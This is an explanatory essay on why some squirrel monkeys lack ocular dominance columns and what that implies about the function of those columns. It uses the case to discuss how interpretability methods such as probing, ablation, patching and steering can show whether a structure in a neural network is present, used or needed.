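# Squirrel monkeys without ocular dominance columns, and how to tell whether a structure in a neural network is used

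## Eye-specific stripes, network features and three claims about a structure

Ocular dominance columns are patches or stripes in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Cells in one stripe respond mainly to the left eye and cells in the next mainly to the right, alternating across nearly all of the area that serves both eyes. Macaques, cats and humans have these stripes. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered them in the 1960s, and an early guess was that they help animals see depth, but some squirrel monkeys lack them. In *The life of the cortical column*, Haueis (2016) notes that sceptics dismiss cortical columns in general as a by-product of development.

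A similar doubt applies to artificial neural networks. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside such networks, keep finding parts that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns or the faces of dogs. The squirrel monkeys seem to suggest that such a part might not matter for what the network does. How far the monkey case applies to networks depends on what kind of thing a stripe is and on what "matters" means.

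### From the eye to layer 4C

Each eye sends about a million nerve fibres towards the brain. Some cross over on the way, so that each half of the brain receives the opposite half of the visual scene from both eyes. A large share of the fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, with one on each side. In a macaque it has six layers, three for each eye, and every layer holds a map of the same half of the scene. The maps are aligned, so a straight line through all six layers meets cells that respond to the same spot, some through the left eye and some through the right. Hubel and Wiesel's 1979 survey, *Brain Mechanisms of Vision*, reports that no cell there responds to both eyes.

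The geniculate cells send fibres to the primary visual cortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue about two millimetres thick. In macaques most of these fibres end in layer 4C, the lower part of the fourth layer. The two eyes' signals remain separate here, but they lie side by side rather than stacked as they were in the geniculate. Strips of layer 4C that receive fibres carrying the left eye's signals alternate with strips that receive the right eye's, and the cells in both are monocular, meaning they respond to only one eye.

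Input from the two eyes begins to mix in the layers above and below layer 4C. A cell there collects input from layer 4C over a distance of up to about a millimetre, and the nearest strip contributes most. Many of these cells are therefore binocular, meaning that they respond to either eye, though usually more strongly to one. Hubel's Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), explains this preference by the cell's position. A cell over the middle of a left-eye strip strongly prefers the left eye, while a cell over the border between two strips may respond about equally to both. "Column" is the usual word because the preference for one eye extends through the whole thickness of the cortex, although it is exclusive only in layer 4C and weaker in the other layers.

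### What Hubel and Wiesel found

In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) reported on 272 cells from sixteen macaques. They advanced a microelectrode, a sharpened tungsten wire that picks up the firing of single cells, through the cortex of an anaesthetised animal while showing lines and spots to each eye in turn. They scored each cell from 1 (responds only to the eye on the opposite side) through 4 (no obvious difference) to 7 (responds only to the eye on the same side). The favoured eye could stay the same from the surface to the white matter when the electrode went straight down, but it switched back and forth when the electrode went in at a slant.

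The columns were harder to establish in cats, whose cortex has regions where cells of every group mingle. Hubel and Wiesel admitted they were not fully convinced of the columns in cats until they had raised some with a squint. According to Haueis, they had cut an eye muscle in newborn kittens, saw no striking effect on the animals' later vision, and nearly gave the project up as a failure. They made one recording anyway and found that almost every cell responded predominantly to one eye. The squint had made clearer a pattern that was too indistinct to trust in a normal cat.

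An electrode records from one line of cells at a time, which makes it hard to determine the shape of a structure. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel still could not tell whether the macaque columns formed a checkerboard, pillars of one eye surrounded by the other, or parallel slabs. They settled the question by destroying a small spot in a single geniculate layer and staining the dying fibre endings in the cortex, which formed parallel stripes. A typical stripe is about 0.4 millimetres wide, and the width of a left-right pair stays near 0.8 millimetres over the entire area. The pattern is otherwise irregular. Stripes fork, or end where a stripe of the other eye forks, and the details differ between macaques and even between the two hemispheres of one animal.

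### Why anyone thought of depth

Because the eyes sit apart, their images differ slightly. Cumming and DeAngelis (2001) define binocular disparities as the differences between the places where matching features fall on the two retinas, and stereopsis as the ability to see depth from them. To signal a disparity, a cell has to compare the two images, so it needs inputs from both eyes that haven't already blended. Stripes keep the two eyes' signals about a given spot separate but within a fraction of a millimetre of each other, which looks convenient for this comparison. Takahata (2024), in *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*, describes this as the original presumption about what the stripes were for.

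Hubel and Wiesel, who discovered the columns, were careful about what they claimed. In 1968 they wrote that they could conclude nothing from their binocular findings about how the brain handles stereoscopic depth. In 1979 they called the function of the columns "still a mystery", and their guess about depth was meant to explain why cells show every grade of eye preference, not why the columns exist. The 1979 article also offers an idea unrelated to depth. The cortex is a two-dimensional surface that has to deal with at least four variables, which are two for position in the scene, one for the tilt of a line and one for eye preference. Dividing the surface finely gives each small region of the scene a complete set of tilts and eye preferences within a millimetre or two of cortex. Both ideas start from how well the pattern would suit a job. Neither article compares the vision of animals with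 stripes to that of animals without them.

### Ways of making the stripes visible

Four methods come up repeatedly in the evidence about squirrel monkeys and other species, and they detect different things.

The oldest method is to inject a tracer into one eye. In the classic version, the tracer is a radioactive amino acid. Cells in the retina take it up and carry it to the geniculate, where some of it passes into the geniculate cells, which carry it to their endings in the cortex. The tracer therefore shows where that eye's input arrives. Hubel recalled that he and Wiesel saw nothing on their first slides. Later he borrowed a dark-field condenser, which makes the silver grains of the photographic emulsion scatter light, and saw the stripes when he looked at the slides again.

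Cytochrome oxidase is an enzyme that cells use to produce energy. When an experimenter silences one eye, waits, and then stains the cortex for the enzyme, the silenced eye's stripes look pale. Takahata argues that the stain mainly reflects the endings of the incoming geniculate fibres, or the branches of cortical cells that those endings touch, so tracer and stain reveal essentially the same thing. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* likewise states that the stain does not register changes in the overall activity of cortical cells, which researchers once thought it measured.

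Activity-dependent genes such as c-Fos and Arc switch on soon after a cell fires. If one eye is silenced and the other is open, cells that the open eye drives strongly enough produce messenger RNA from these genes. Staining for this RNA maps eye preference in all layers, including those that geniculate fibres do not reach. Takahata considers this the most sensitive method available, but cautions that each method shows a different aspect of the stripes.

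Calcium imaging works in the living animal. When a nerve cell fires, calcium flows into it and makes an indicator inside the cell glow more brightly. A microscope can follow many cells at once while the experimenter stimulates one eye and then the other, which shows each cell's eye preference. The usual drawback is that the microscope covers only a small part of the visual cortex.

So an animal can in principle show stripes by one method and not by another. The inputs from each eye might arrive in separate strips, while the cells mix those inputs and respond to both eyes nearly everywhere.

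### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

Researchers can inspect every number inside an artificial neural network, though it has no tissue to stain. A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good model continues with "are", although the nearest noun is singular.

A unit in the network roughly corresponds to a cell. It multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight learned in training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. For example, one unit in the model might have a high activation whenever the subject of the sentence is plural.

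A feature is a property of the input, such as the subject being plural, that a unit or a direction responds to. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units, for example unit 12 up, unit 40 down and unit 95 slightly up.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a computation. In language models the parts often include attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. A circuit for the example might consist of a head that carries "plural" from "keys" to the end of the phrase and a few units that then raise the score of "are".

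A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. For example, the researcher might run a thousand sentences through the network, label each one by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the subject's number can be decoded from the activations, whether or not the network itself uses the information there.

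Ablation means removing or blanking a part to see what changes. The researcher might set the attention head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and check whether the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

Patching replaces activations from one input with activations from another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The key to the cabinet", save the head's output, and insert it while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet". If the prediction changes from "are" to "is", it has changed to match the inserted activations.

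Steering adds or suppresses a feature's direction while the network runs. Adding the plural direction while the network processes "The key to the cabinet" might make it write "are". That would show that the network can respond to the direction, perhaps at a strength the direction never reaches on ordinary text.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use it because single units often respond to several unrelated things. If one unit responds to both plural nouns and furniture, for example, the autoencoder may learn a separate feature for each.

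Like the stains, probes and sparse autoencoders reveal structure without changing the system. In ablation, patching and steering, researchers change the network and observe the output.

### Present, used, needed

Someone who says that a structure matters may be claiming that it is present, used or needed. A structure is present if a stated method detects it. It is used if it contributes to the behaviour of this particular system through the system's normal pathway. It is needed if no system of that kind can do the task without it.

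Suppose Anna lives on one bank of a river and works on the other. An aerial photograph shows a bridge, so the bridge is present. The photograph doesn't show whether Anna uses it, because she could also take a ferry. Even if she drives over the bridge every morning, it isn't needed, since her neighbour Ben gets to work by ferry. A structure can also be used without being present in the sense defined here. If Anna's road ran through a tunnel under the river, she would use the tunnel every day, but it wouldn't appear in the photograph.

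The fact that a task requires a structure doesn't show that the structure exists or is used, either. In a second town, with no ferry or tunnel, people would need a bridge to drive across. The town still might not have one, perhaps because nobody there drives across.

Each step from one claim to another requires an extra premise. Going from "needed" to "used" requires that the system actually does the task. Going from "used" to "present" requires a method that would detect any structure in use, and going from "used" to "needed" requires that the system has no other way to do the task. Going from "present" to "used" requires investigating directly whether the system uses the structure.

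Ben corresponds to the squirrel monkeys without ocular dominance columns. He gets to work without the bridge, so the bridge is not needed for getting to work. If the ferry takes him forty minutes longer, though, the bridge may still be needed for getting there by nine, so a claim about need has to specify the task. Ben's commute shows that the bridge does nothing for Anna only if the two of them travel in the same way, which is in doubt. Closing the bridge for a day is not a clean test either. Anna might take the ferry that morning and arrive on time, which would be poor evidence about how she crosses on other days.

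### Tuning, connection, layout

"Structure" is also ambiguous. It can mean tuning (what the cells or units respond to), the connections between them, or layout (where the cells lie relative to one another).

The stripes are a feature of how cells are arranged. If we moved every cell in a macaque's visual cortex to a random position, stretching its fibres to keep the same connections, the stripes would disappear. Each monocular cell would still respond to its one eye, and each binocular cell to both. Signals would take longer to travel along the stretched fibres, so the original layout might well benefit the animal. But showing that the stripes do nothing would not show that monocular cells, or the wiring between the two eyes' inputs, do nothing.

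In a real cortex, a cell's position, connections and eye preference are related. A cell above layer 4C gets most of its input from the nearest stripe, so its position influences its connections, which determine which eye it prefers. Losing the stripes could therefore coincide with changes in tuning or wiring, and the only way to find out is to measure them.

In a standard artificial network the shuffling experiment is easy to carry out, and it has no effect whatever. Take a layer that computes activations $h = \sigma(W_1 x)$ from its input $x$, where $W_1$ holds the weights and $\sigma$ is the simple function that each unit applies to its own sum. The next layer computes $W_2 h$. Now reorder the units with a permutation matrix $P$, and let each unit keep its incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer then computes

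$$W_2 P^{T} \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2 \sigma(W_1 x),$$

which is what it computed before, because $\sigma$ treats every unit alike and $P^{T}P$ is the identity. The order of the units in such a layer is bookkeeping. A feature is a matter of tuning and a circuit a matter of connection, and both survive the shuffle intact. Nothing in the layer corresponds to a stripe unless its designers give the units positions and make those positions count during training.

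## Squirrel monkeys with and without the stripes

Squirrel monkeys are small New World monkeys, and only some of them have ocular dominance columns. Those without columns are the closest natural equivalent to the macaque cortex in the thought experiment, which keeps its cells but loses its stripes. The match is imperfect because these monkeys grew up without stripes rather than having their cells moved, so their wiring may also have developed differently.

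### Conflicting anatomy, 1978 to 2003

Hendrickson and various colleagues looked for the stripes in three of the earliest studies and did not find them in squirrel monkeys. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* cites all three as evidence that the two eyes' fibres do not separate in most squirrel monkeys. In 1978 the researchers followed tracer from the eye to the cortex. In 1979 they stimulated one eye and measured the uptake of a radioactive sugar, which shows where cells are active. In 1985 they removed one eye and looked for pale stripes in the cortex, and found them in macaques but not in squirrel monkeys.

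Nobody had found anything unusual about squirrel monkeys' eyesight that could be linked to the missing ocular dominance columns. In 1995 Margaret Livingstone and her co-authors, including Hubel, suggested that the columns might serve no purpose.

In 1996, Livingstone reported that normal squirrel monkeys lack columns but that a squint early in life makes columns form, and that these can be large and clear. A squint points the eyes at different places, so their signals rarely match. If mismatched signals drive the two eyes' fibres apart, squirrel monkeys can form columns, but ordinary vision prevents it.

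Horton and Hocking, however, found stripes in squirrel monkeys without a squint. In four normal animals, they injected one tracer into the left eye and a different one into the right. Each tracer labelled an irregular mosaic of columns throughout the primary visual cortex, and each mosaic filled the gaps in the other. This fit showed that the columns belonged to the two eyes, whereas blotches from a single tracer might have reflected some other kind of patch. The columns averaged 225 micrometres in width, a little over half the width of a macaque's, and were less sharply separated.

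They were also much clearer in the upper half of layer 4C than in the lower half. Tracer leakage in the geniculate could partly explain the difference. In the geniculate layers that feed the lower half, inputs from the two eyes mix extensively, so tracer can leak from left-eye cells into nearby right-eye cells, travel to the right eye's columns, and blur the pattern. Leakage might also explain why some tracer studies found no stripes, but it cannot explain the 1985 result, because removing an eye involves no tracer. Later work disagrees about the layer. In the 2021 study, animals that had stripes had them mainly in the lower half of 4C and in the part of the cortex that serves peripheral vision.

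In 2003 Daniel Adams and Horton found all of these patterns within one species. Some of their squirrel monkeys had columns like a macaque's, others had none, and one had clear columns in part of its primary visual cortex but no sign of them in the rest. The last case is the most surprising because both parts of the cortex had the same genes and upbringing, so whatever determines whether columns form can evidently have different results in different parts of one brain.

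### What a squint does

Such variation between normal animals makes the squint experiment hard to interpret. Adams and Horton (2006), in *Ocular dominance columns in strabismus*, gave five one-week-old squirrel monkeys a squint and compared them with 16 control animals. All five had well-developed, widely spaced columns. The controls ranged from having no columns to having columns like those of the animals with a squint. Adams and Horton concluded that they could not tell whether a squint affects the columns. No animal can serve as its own control, because the experimenters see its columns only once.

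A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on the controls. Suppose that 4 of the 16 had columns as strong as those of the squint-eyed animals. That makes nine animals with strong columns out of 21. If the squint had no effect, the chance that those nine would happen to include all five squint-eyed animals is

$$\binom{9}{5} \Big/ \binom{21}{5} = \frac{126}{20349} \approx 0.6\%.$$

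If 8 of the 16 controls had strong columns, the chance rises to about 6%, and if 12 did, it is about 30%. The five animals would be good evidence in the first case and almost none in the last. Even in the first case, the evidence is good only if the animals are independent draws from one population. Adams and Horton warn of uncontrolled genetic influences, and five animals from a family prone to strong columns would have them with or without a squint.

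The squint-eyed monkeys also provide evidence about what the columns are for. Stereopsis depends on both eyes pointing at the same thing, and theirs did not. Their columns were still as well developed as any in the study, so an animal can have good columns even when its misaligned eyes make it hard to use them for depth perception.

### Five animals with no stripes

In the 2021 study, Shuiyu Li, Takahata and two colleagues tested whether more sensitive staining would reveal stripes that older methods had missed. This was plausible because the same staining had revealed stripes in owl monkeys. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* reports on five adult squirrel monkeys. Three had lost the left eye to surgery 14 to 30 days earlier. The other two had been injected in the left eye two days earlier with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve signals. Li and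 colleagues flattened the cortex, cut it parallel to the surface and pieced the sections together into maps of layer 4. They stained for cytochrome oxidase and for the RNA of an activity-dependent gene. Both stains were uniform across layer 4 in every animal.

Uniform staining is evidence that stripes are absent only if the eye was silenced. Li and colleagues checked this in the geniculate, where each layer serves one eye. In the three animals with a missing eye, that eye's layers stained more weakly, as expected. In the two poisoned animals, the layers looked alike. They suggest that two days may have been too short or that the poison may not have fully silenced the eye. Cytochrome oxidase takes days to respond to a change in activity, so the lack of stripes in its staining is weak evidence of absence in these two animals. Activity-dependent genes respond within about half an hour, so they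 are a better test if the eye was still silent when the animals died. On a cautious reading, the study has three solid cases of absence and two weaker ones.

Outside layer 4 the gene staining did form patches, which coincided with "blobs", small regions rich in cytochrome oxidase. Li and colleagues compared the two hemispheres to check whether these patches were eye territories. This is unlikely, because the blobs were more active than their surroundings in both hemispheres. With the left eye silenced, blobs that received input mainly from the eye on their own side would have been quiet in the left hemisphere and active in the right, and blobs that favoured the opposite eye would have shown the reverse pattern.

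The five animals may also have been related. The authors raise this possibility because they found no variation, although earlier work had found a lot.

### How many squirrel monkeys lack stripes?

The 2021 study describes most normal squirrel monkeys as lacking columns. Some simple arithmetic, again not taken from the papers, shows how far its own five animals support that. Let $q$ be the share of squirrel monkeys without stripes. If the five were a random sample, the chance that all of them would lack stripes is $q^5$. This chance falls to 5% when

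$$q = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55.$$

If the share were below 55%, the probability of this result would be less than one in twenty. In that sense 55% is a 95% lower bound, and "most" looks justified.

The same reasoning applies to Horton and Hocking's four animals, all of which had stripes. If a fraction $q$ of squirrel monkeys lack stripes, the chance that all four have them is $(1-q)^4$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.53. The upper bound from this sample is therefore 53%, which is incompatible with the lower bound of 55% from the other sample if both were drawn from the same population.

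Pooling the samples gives five stripeless animals out of nine and reduces the lower bound to about 25%, but it hides the difference between the two groups. If all nine animals came from one population and the methods were equally sensitive, the chance that the five stripeless animals would be exactly Li's five is 1 in 126, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The animals may have come from different stocks, or two interlocking tracers may reveal a faint pattern that an observer would miss in a single stain.

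The 55% lower bound would be weakened further if Li's monkeys were close relatives and their shared genes determined whether they had stripes. The five might then provide little more information than a single animal, for which the lower bound is 5%. If we ignore relatedness and count only the three animals with a missing eye, the lower bound is 37%.

The claim that some squirrel monkeys lack stripes still holds, because Adams and Horton's controls, examined in one laboratory, included animals with and without columns. But the proportion of squirrel monkeys without stripes remains uncertain, and this matters for the evidence about depth.

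### One-eyed cells without one-eyed stripes

Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, recorded from single cells in nine squirrel monkeys and afterwards labelled the columns in layer 4C to see which animals had them. In three animals without columns, they also recorded inside layer 4C, where 20% of the cells were monocular.

Monocular cells can therefore exist without stripes, so some of the tuning survives when the layout is gone. But only 20% of the cells were monocular, whereas virtually every cell in layer 4C of a macaque is, so most of the cells at this stage had already mixed the two eyes' signals. Livingstone had instead described squirrel monkey cells as mostly monocular. The animals may have differed, or the two laboratories may have distinguished "monocular" from "strongly prefers one eye" differently. Either result shows that monocular cells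 don't require stripes. If Livingstone's description holds for layer 4C in stripeless animals, the stripes make even less difference to tuning than Adams and Horton's recordings suggest.

It is worth asking how a cell could end up monocular without a stripe around it. In a macaque the explanation is position: a cell in the middle of a left-eye strip has only left-eye fibres within reach. Suppose instead that the two eyes' fibres are thoroughly mixed and that a cell takes input from $n$ of them at random. The chance that all $n$ come from the same eye is

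$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

The probability that all of a cell's fibres come from the same eye by chance is 25% for three fibres, 12.5% for four and 0.2% for ten. So chance alone could produce 20% monocular cells if each cell effectively received input from three or four fibres. If cells receive input from many more, something must be sorting the inputs cell by cell, on a scale too fine to appear as stripes. The 2021 staining fits either possibility, because strongly and weakly labelled cells in layer 4 were intermixed with no visible grouping.

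The low share of monocular cells could result from the missing stripes, or it could be typical of squirrel monkeys in general. The layer 4C recordings can't distinguish these explanations because they come only from animals without stripes. Outside layer 4C, Adams and Horton could compare squirrel monkeys with and without stripes. In both groups, cells were more likely than macaque cells to respond to either eye.

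The blobs also differ between squirrel monkeys and macaques, even when the squirrel monkeys have ocular dominance columns. In macaques, each row of blobs lines up with a column, and one class of geniculate fibres brings each blob input from only one eye. In squirrel monkeys, the blobs bear no spatial relation to any columns, and those fibres bring input from both eyes.

That finding seems to make comparing striped with stripeless squirrel monkeys fairly clean, because much else about their visual cortex seems to be the same. It also seems to make drawing conclusions about macaques riskier, because the stripes may connect to the rest of a macaque's cortex in ways that they do not in a squirrel monkey.

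### The monkey that responded to depth

The claim that squirrel monkeys have stereopsis without ocular dominance columns rests largely on one animal. In a 1995 study, Livingstone and colleagues showed it random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of dot patterns containing a shape that can be seen only by comparing the two eyes' images. They measured the monkey's visually evoked potentials, the small voltage changes that a visual stimulus causes in the brain, and found responses consistent with the depth cues in the patterns. But Takahata points out that nobody checked whether this monkey had columns.

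A related experiment on people shows how such a test works and how it can mislead. Livingstone (1996), in *Differences between Stereopsis, Interocular Correlation and Binocularity*, showed six subjects a field of red and green squares through goggles that gave each eye a separate image. A central region moved back and forth in depth once a second, with a disparity of 40 minutes of arc in each direction. Because the squares changed at random 15 times a second, only cells that combined the two eyes' signals could respond to the jumps. An electrode on the scalp over the primary visual cortex recorded the response, and Livingstone averaged 200 one-second stretches to separate it from the noise.

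Livingstone then adjusted the red until it was as bright as the green. Most subjects lost the sense of depth, and the evoked response disappeared or shrank greatly. A second test replaced the central region's movement in depth with an alternation between identical images in the two eyes and reversed ones, in which one eye saw red wherever the other saw green. The response to this alternation persisted when the colors were equally bright, and in most subjects it was larger. She inferred that many cells with input from both eyes respond to changes in how well the images match but play no part in stereopsis.

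So a brain can register agreement between the eyes when the subject sees no depth. Any part of the 1995 monkey's response that reflected changes in this agreement is therefore poor evidence of stereopsis. A response to shifts in depth is better evidence, but it shows only that the cortex carries the signal, not that the monkey could act on it.

It also would not show how finely the monkey could judge depth. The steps in the human experiment were 40 minutes of arc (2,400 seconds of arc). Livingstone measured the precision of her own depth judgements in seconds of arc, by lining up a bar with two others six metres away. An animal might respond to large steps but do badly with small ones. If stripes help only with fine depth, a test with large steps would miss their contribution.

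A behavioural test would settle more. One could reward a monkey for choosing the nearer of two random-dot shapes, then shrink the disparity until its choices fell to chance. Neither the 2021 study nor Takahata's 2024 review cites such a test in squirrel monkeys, and both rely on the single animal from 1995. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* adds that squirrel monkeys' visual acuity is as good as that of humans, but one of the two studies it cites for this appears from its title to be about rhesus monkeys. Acuity also doesn't require both eyes, so it is a weak guide to a structure that involves both.

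The 1995 monkey, the only squirrel monkey with evidence of stereopsis, may well have had stripes. Without other evidence, the probability that it had none is $q$, the share of squirrel monkeys without stripes. Based on Li's sample alone, $q$ is above one half, but based on the pooled sample it could be as low as a quarter.

### From absence to "not needed", and from there to "not used"

The argument that the stripes do nothing for depth can be set out in six steps:

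1. Some squirrel monkeys have no ocular dominance columns.
2. Those monkeys see depth as well as animals with columns do.
3. If some animals do a task equally well without a structure, the structure is not needed for that task.
4. So the columns are not needed for seeing depth.
5. If a structure is not needed for a task, animals that have it do not use it for that task.
6. So the columns do nothing for depth in the animals that have them.

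Horton and Adams's 2005 thesis that the columns have no function goes further still, since it covers every possible task.

The first step is secure, but the second is not. One monkey that showed normal stereopsis in a behavioural test and was later found to have no stripes in its cortex would be enough to refute the claim that the stripes are needed for stereopsis. The exact share of stripeless animals would not matter, but both findings have to come from the same animal. So far, researchers have examined the anatomy of monkeys without testing their depth vision, and have found a depth response in a monkey whose anatomy they did not examine.

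The third step follows from what "needed" means, but it leaves room for argument about what counts as an animal of the same kind. A stripeless squirrel monkey with good stereopsis would show that a primate can do without stripes, but someone could still argue that macaques cannot. The 2021 study suggests that stripes may be essential in most primates and that squirrel monkeys may have a method of their own, such as combining the angle between the eyes with information about whether the two images match. A monkey that turned its eyes inward until the images matched could in principle judge distance from the angle.

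The recordings give this proposal some support, though it can look like an excuse for keeping the stripes important. They show that even squirrel monkeys with stripes combine the two eyes' signals more widely than macaques do. But the proposal would not help to explain a difference, or the lack of one, between squirrel monkeys with and without stripes, because if the species has its own method, both groups presumably share it.

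Step 5 fails even if the earlier steps hold, because how one animal does a task doesn't show how another does it. Two squirrel monkeys could have equally good stereopsis but different wiring. In the first, a cell that compares input from the two eyes sits near the border between two stripes and draws on both. In the second, such a cell draws on left-eye and right-eye cells scattered around it. Damage to the wiring across the borders might badly harm the first monkey's depth vision, even though the second monkey sees depth equally well without any borders.

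Evidence about use has to come from animals with stripes, and some exists for macaques. It concerns one particular way in which the stripes might matter for depth. In the disparity energy model, a standard account of how cells detect disparity, a cell adds the signals from the two eyes and squares the sum. If the left eye's signal has strength 1 and the right eye's has strength $r$, the response is proportional to

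$$1 + r^2 + 2r\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ depends on the disparity. Only the last term carries information about depth. Its size relative to the rest is $2r/(1+r^2)$, which equals 1 when the eyes contribute equally, 0.8 when one is half as strong as the other, and about 0.2 when one is a tenth as strong. On this model, cells with no eye preference should be the most sensitive to depth. Such cells tend to lie over the borders between stripes, so the stripes would also mark out where depth sensitivity is high and low.

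In *Ocular dominance predicts neither strength nor class of disparity selectivity*, Read and Cumming (2004) tested the prediction in the macaque primary visual cortex with random-dot patterns. They found that a cell's eye preference did not predict how strongly it was tuned to disparity or the shape of its tuning. A cell's position relative to the stripes is therefore little help in predicting how well it signals depth, which counts against the idea that the stripes sort cells by their usefulness for stereopsis. The stripes may still help in some other way, for example by keeping the fibres from the two eyes close together.

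A squirrel monkey like the one with stripes in only part of its cortex would allow a more direct test. Each part of the primary visual cortex serves a particular part of the visual scene, so an experimenter could compare the animal's depth judgements in regions of the scene served by striped and stripeless cortex. The animal's genes, general health and training would be the same for both. The two regions would have to be equally far from the centre of gaze, because vision is coarser towards the edge and squirrel monkeys' stripes tend to occur in cortex that serves the periphery. Worse judgements in the region served by stripeless cortex would suggest that the stripes, or something that accompanies them, contribute to depth vision. Equal judgements would show that stripeless cortex can support depth vision, but the striped cortex might still use its stripes to do so.

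Such an animal is hard to find in practice. Staining requires the animal's death, so experimenters would have to train and test a number of monkeys first and learn only later which, if any, had stripes in the right places. Imaging the living cortex could identify some candidates in advance, but only in the parts a microscope or camera can reach.

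## Stripes in other species and what might explain them

The squirrel monkeys are part of a broader case against the stripes, based on comparing species. Horton and Adams made that case in 2005, in a review marking fifty years of research on cortical columns. Haueis quotes their "disappointing realization that the column may have no function", which referred to columns in general. Vernon Mountcastle introduced the term in the 1950s for vertical groups of cells in the cat's touch cortex that respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or rotation of a joint. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* points out that stained sections of touch cortex show no boundaries between these groups, although the cells' responses change abruptly about every half millimetre. The eye stripes make a better test because anatomists can see the boundaries between them in many species.

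If the stripes support some visual ability, species that have them should be better at it than species that lack them. In their review, Horton and Adams found no ability that fitted this pattern. Purves and colleagues had already argued in 1992 that columnar patterns are "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation", a passage quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*.

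Some researchers still treat columns as the cortex's processing units. *Columnar connectome* does this partly because the cells in a column share a preference and respond together to a suitable stimulus. But a shared preference describes how the cells are tuned rather than how they are arranged.

The comparison needs reliable lists of which species have stripes and what each species can see. The list of visual abilities was always short, and the list of species with stripes has changed a great deal.

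### Head-cocking

Many monkeys cock their heads from side to side when they look at something, and this behaviour once seemed to be linked to faint or missing stripes. *Variations in Visual Cortex Organization in Primates* (Allman, 1988) compared a 1980 survey of head-cocking in 40 primate species with the anatomy. Most New World monkeys cock their heads, and most of those that anatomists had examined had faint stripes or none. Spider monkeys, which are New World monkeys with clear stripes, rarely do it. Neither do humans or galagos, which are small nocturnal primates with stripes. Allman wondered whether head-cocking is a way of scanning a scene that is somehow incompatible with the stripes.

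The link between head-cocking and faint or missing stripes has not held up well. Talapoins, the smallest Old World monkeys, cock their heads, and in 1988 nobody knew what their visual cortex looked like. Takahata now lists them among the species with stripes, along with capuchins, which Allman had grouped with the monkeys that have faint stripes or none. Body size may explain some of the remaining link, since Allman noted that stripes tend to occur in larger primates and head-cocking in smaller ones.

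Allman's chapter also mentions an unpublished experiment in which owl monkeys readily told random-dot stereograms apart. Anatomists then believed that owl monkeys had no stripes, so the result suggested that an animal could see depth without them. In one respect this was better evidence than the squirrel monkey of 1995, because the owl monkeys had to act on what they saw, but it depended on owl monkeys really having no stripes.

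### Owl monkeys and marmosets

In 2007 Kaskan, Lu and colleagues looked for ocular dominance columns in six owl monkeys, using a method nobody had tried on the species for this purpose (*Intrinsic-signal optical imaging reveals cryptic ocular dominance columns in primary visual cortex*). They exposed each anaesthetised monkey's visual cortex, lit it with red light and photographed it while shutters let the monkey see moving gratings through one eye at a time. Active cortex reflects the light slightly differently because its blood supply changes. When they subtracted the right-eye pictures from the left-eye pictures, all six monkeys showed alternating round patches, roughly 300 to 400 micrometres across.

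Tracer studies had shown the two eyes' fibres overlapping in layer 4 of this species, with a patchy pattern in only one animal. Kaskan and colleagues suggest that the fibres may arrive evenly mixed and that inhibition between cortical cells then produces groups that respond more to one eye, especially in the layers above. The patch sizes depend somewhat on the analysis, which assigned only the most strongly biased half of the cortex to either eye. The patches seem to be real, since later gene staining also showed them, but their extent differs between methods. Takahata reports that the pattern continues into the second visual area, where Kaskan and colleagues saw no patches.

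The owl monkeys that could see depth apparently do so without stripes, if "stripes" means separate territories for the incoming fibres. If it means groups of cells that prefer the same eye, these monkeys do have stripes, so they don't show that an animal can see depth without them.

Marmosets have a longer history of contradictory reports. Many reviews and textbooks say that young marmosets have stripes and lose them as they mature. Takahata traces this claim to a single tracer study that used few animals at each age, cut the cortex only crosswise, and did not specify which part of the visual area it examined. In *Monocular inhibition reveals temporal and spatial changes in gene expression*, Nakagami, Watakabe and Yamamori (2013) injected tetrodotoxin into one eye of eleven adults. They kept the animals in the dark for one or two days so that RNA from earlier activity would disappear, then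 exposed most of them to bright light for between 24 minutes and four hours. Expression of activity-dependent genes formed columns from layer 2 to layer 6 in all the animals with a silenced eye.

A year later, a review of marmoset vision, *A simpler primate brain*, stated that no electrode or optical imaging experiment had given strong evidence of functional columns in any individual marmoset. It suggested that the separation seen in some adult primates might be "leftovers" of a developmental process that depends heavily on chance. The two publications do not quite contradict each other, because the earlier evidence came from gene staining, which the review's statement did not cover.

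### Rats and mice

Early studies concluded that rodents have no stripes, and by Takahata's account nobody tried again for more than four decades. Researchers returned to the question because of a clue in Long-Evans rats, a pigmented laboratory strain. The fibres that connect these rats' two hemispheres end in patches in the visual cortex, and in other species such patches usually occur with ocular dominance columns. When researchers injected a tracer into one eye, they found that it also formed patches in the visual cortex. Electrode recordings and gene staining supported this finding, and the patches ran from layer 2 to layer 6.

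Albino rats of two common strains, Wistar and Sprague-Dawley, have no such patches. Albinism reduces the number of fibres that run from an eye to its own side of the brain, and in albino rats the two eyes' maps of the scene are also misaligned in the cortex. Crossing a Long-Evans father with a Wistar mother gives offspring with patches. Comparing depth vision in rats with and without patches would not isolate the effect of the patches, because albino rats differ in too many other ways. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* notes more generally that mutations that disrupt columns often cause other wiring defects.

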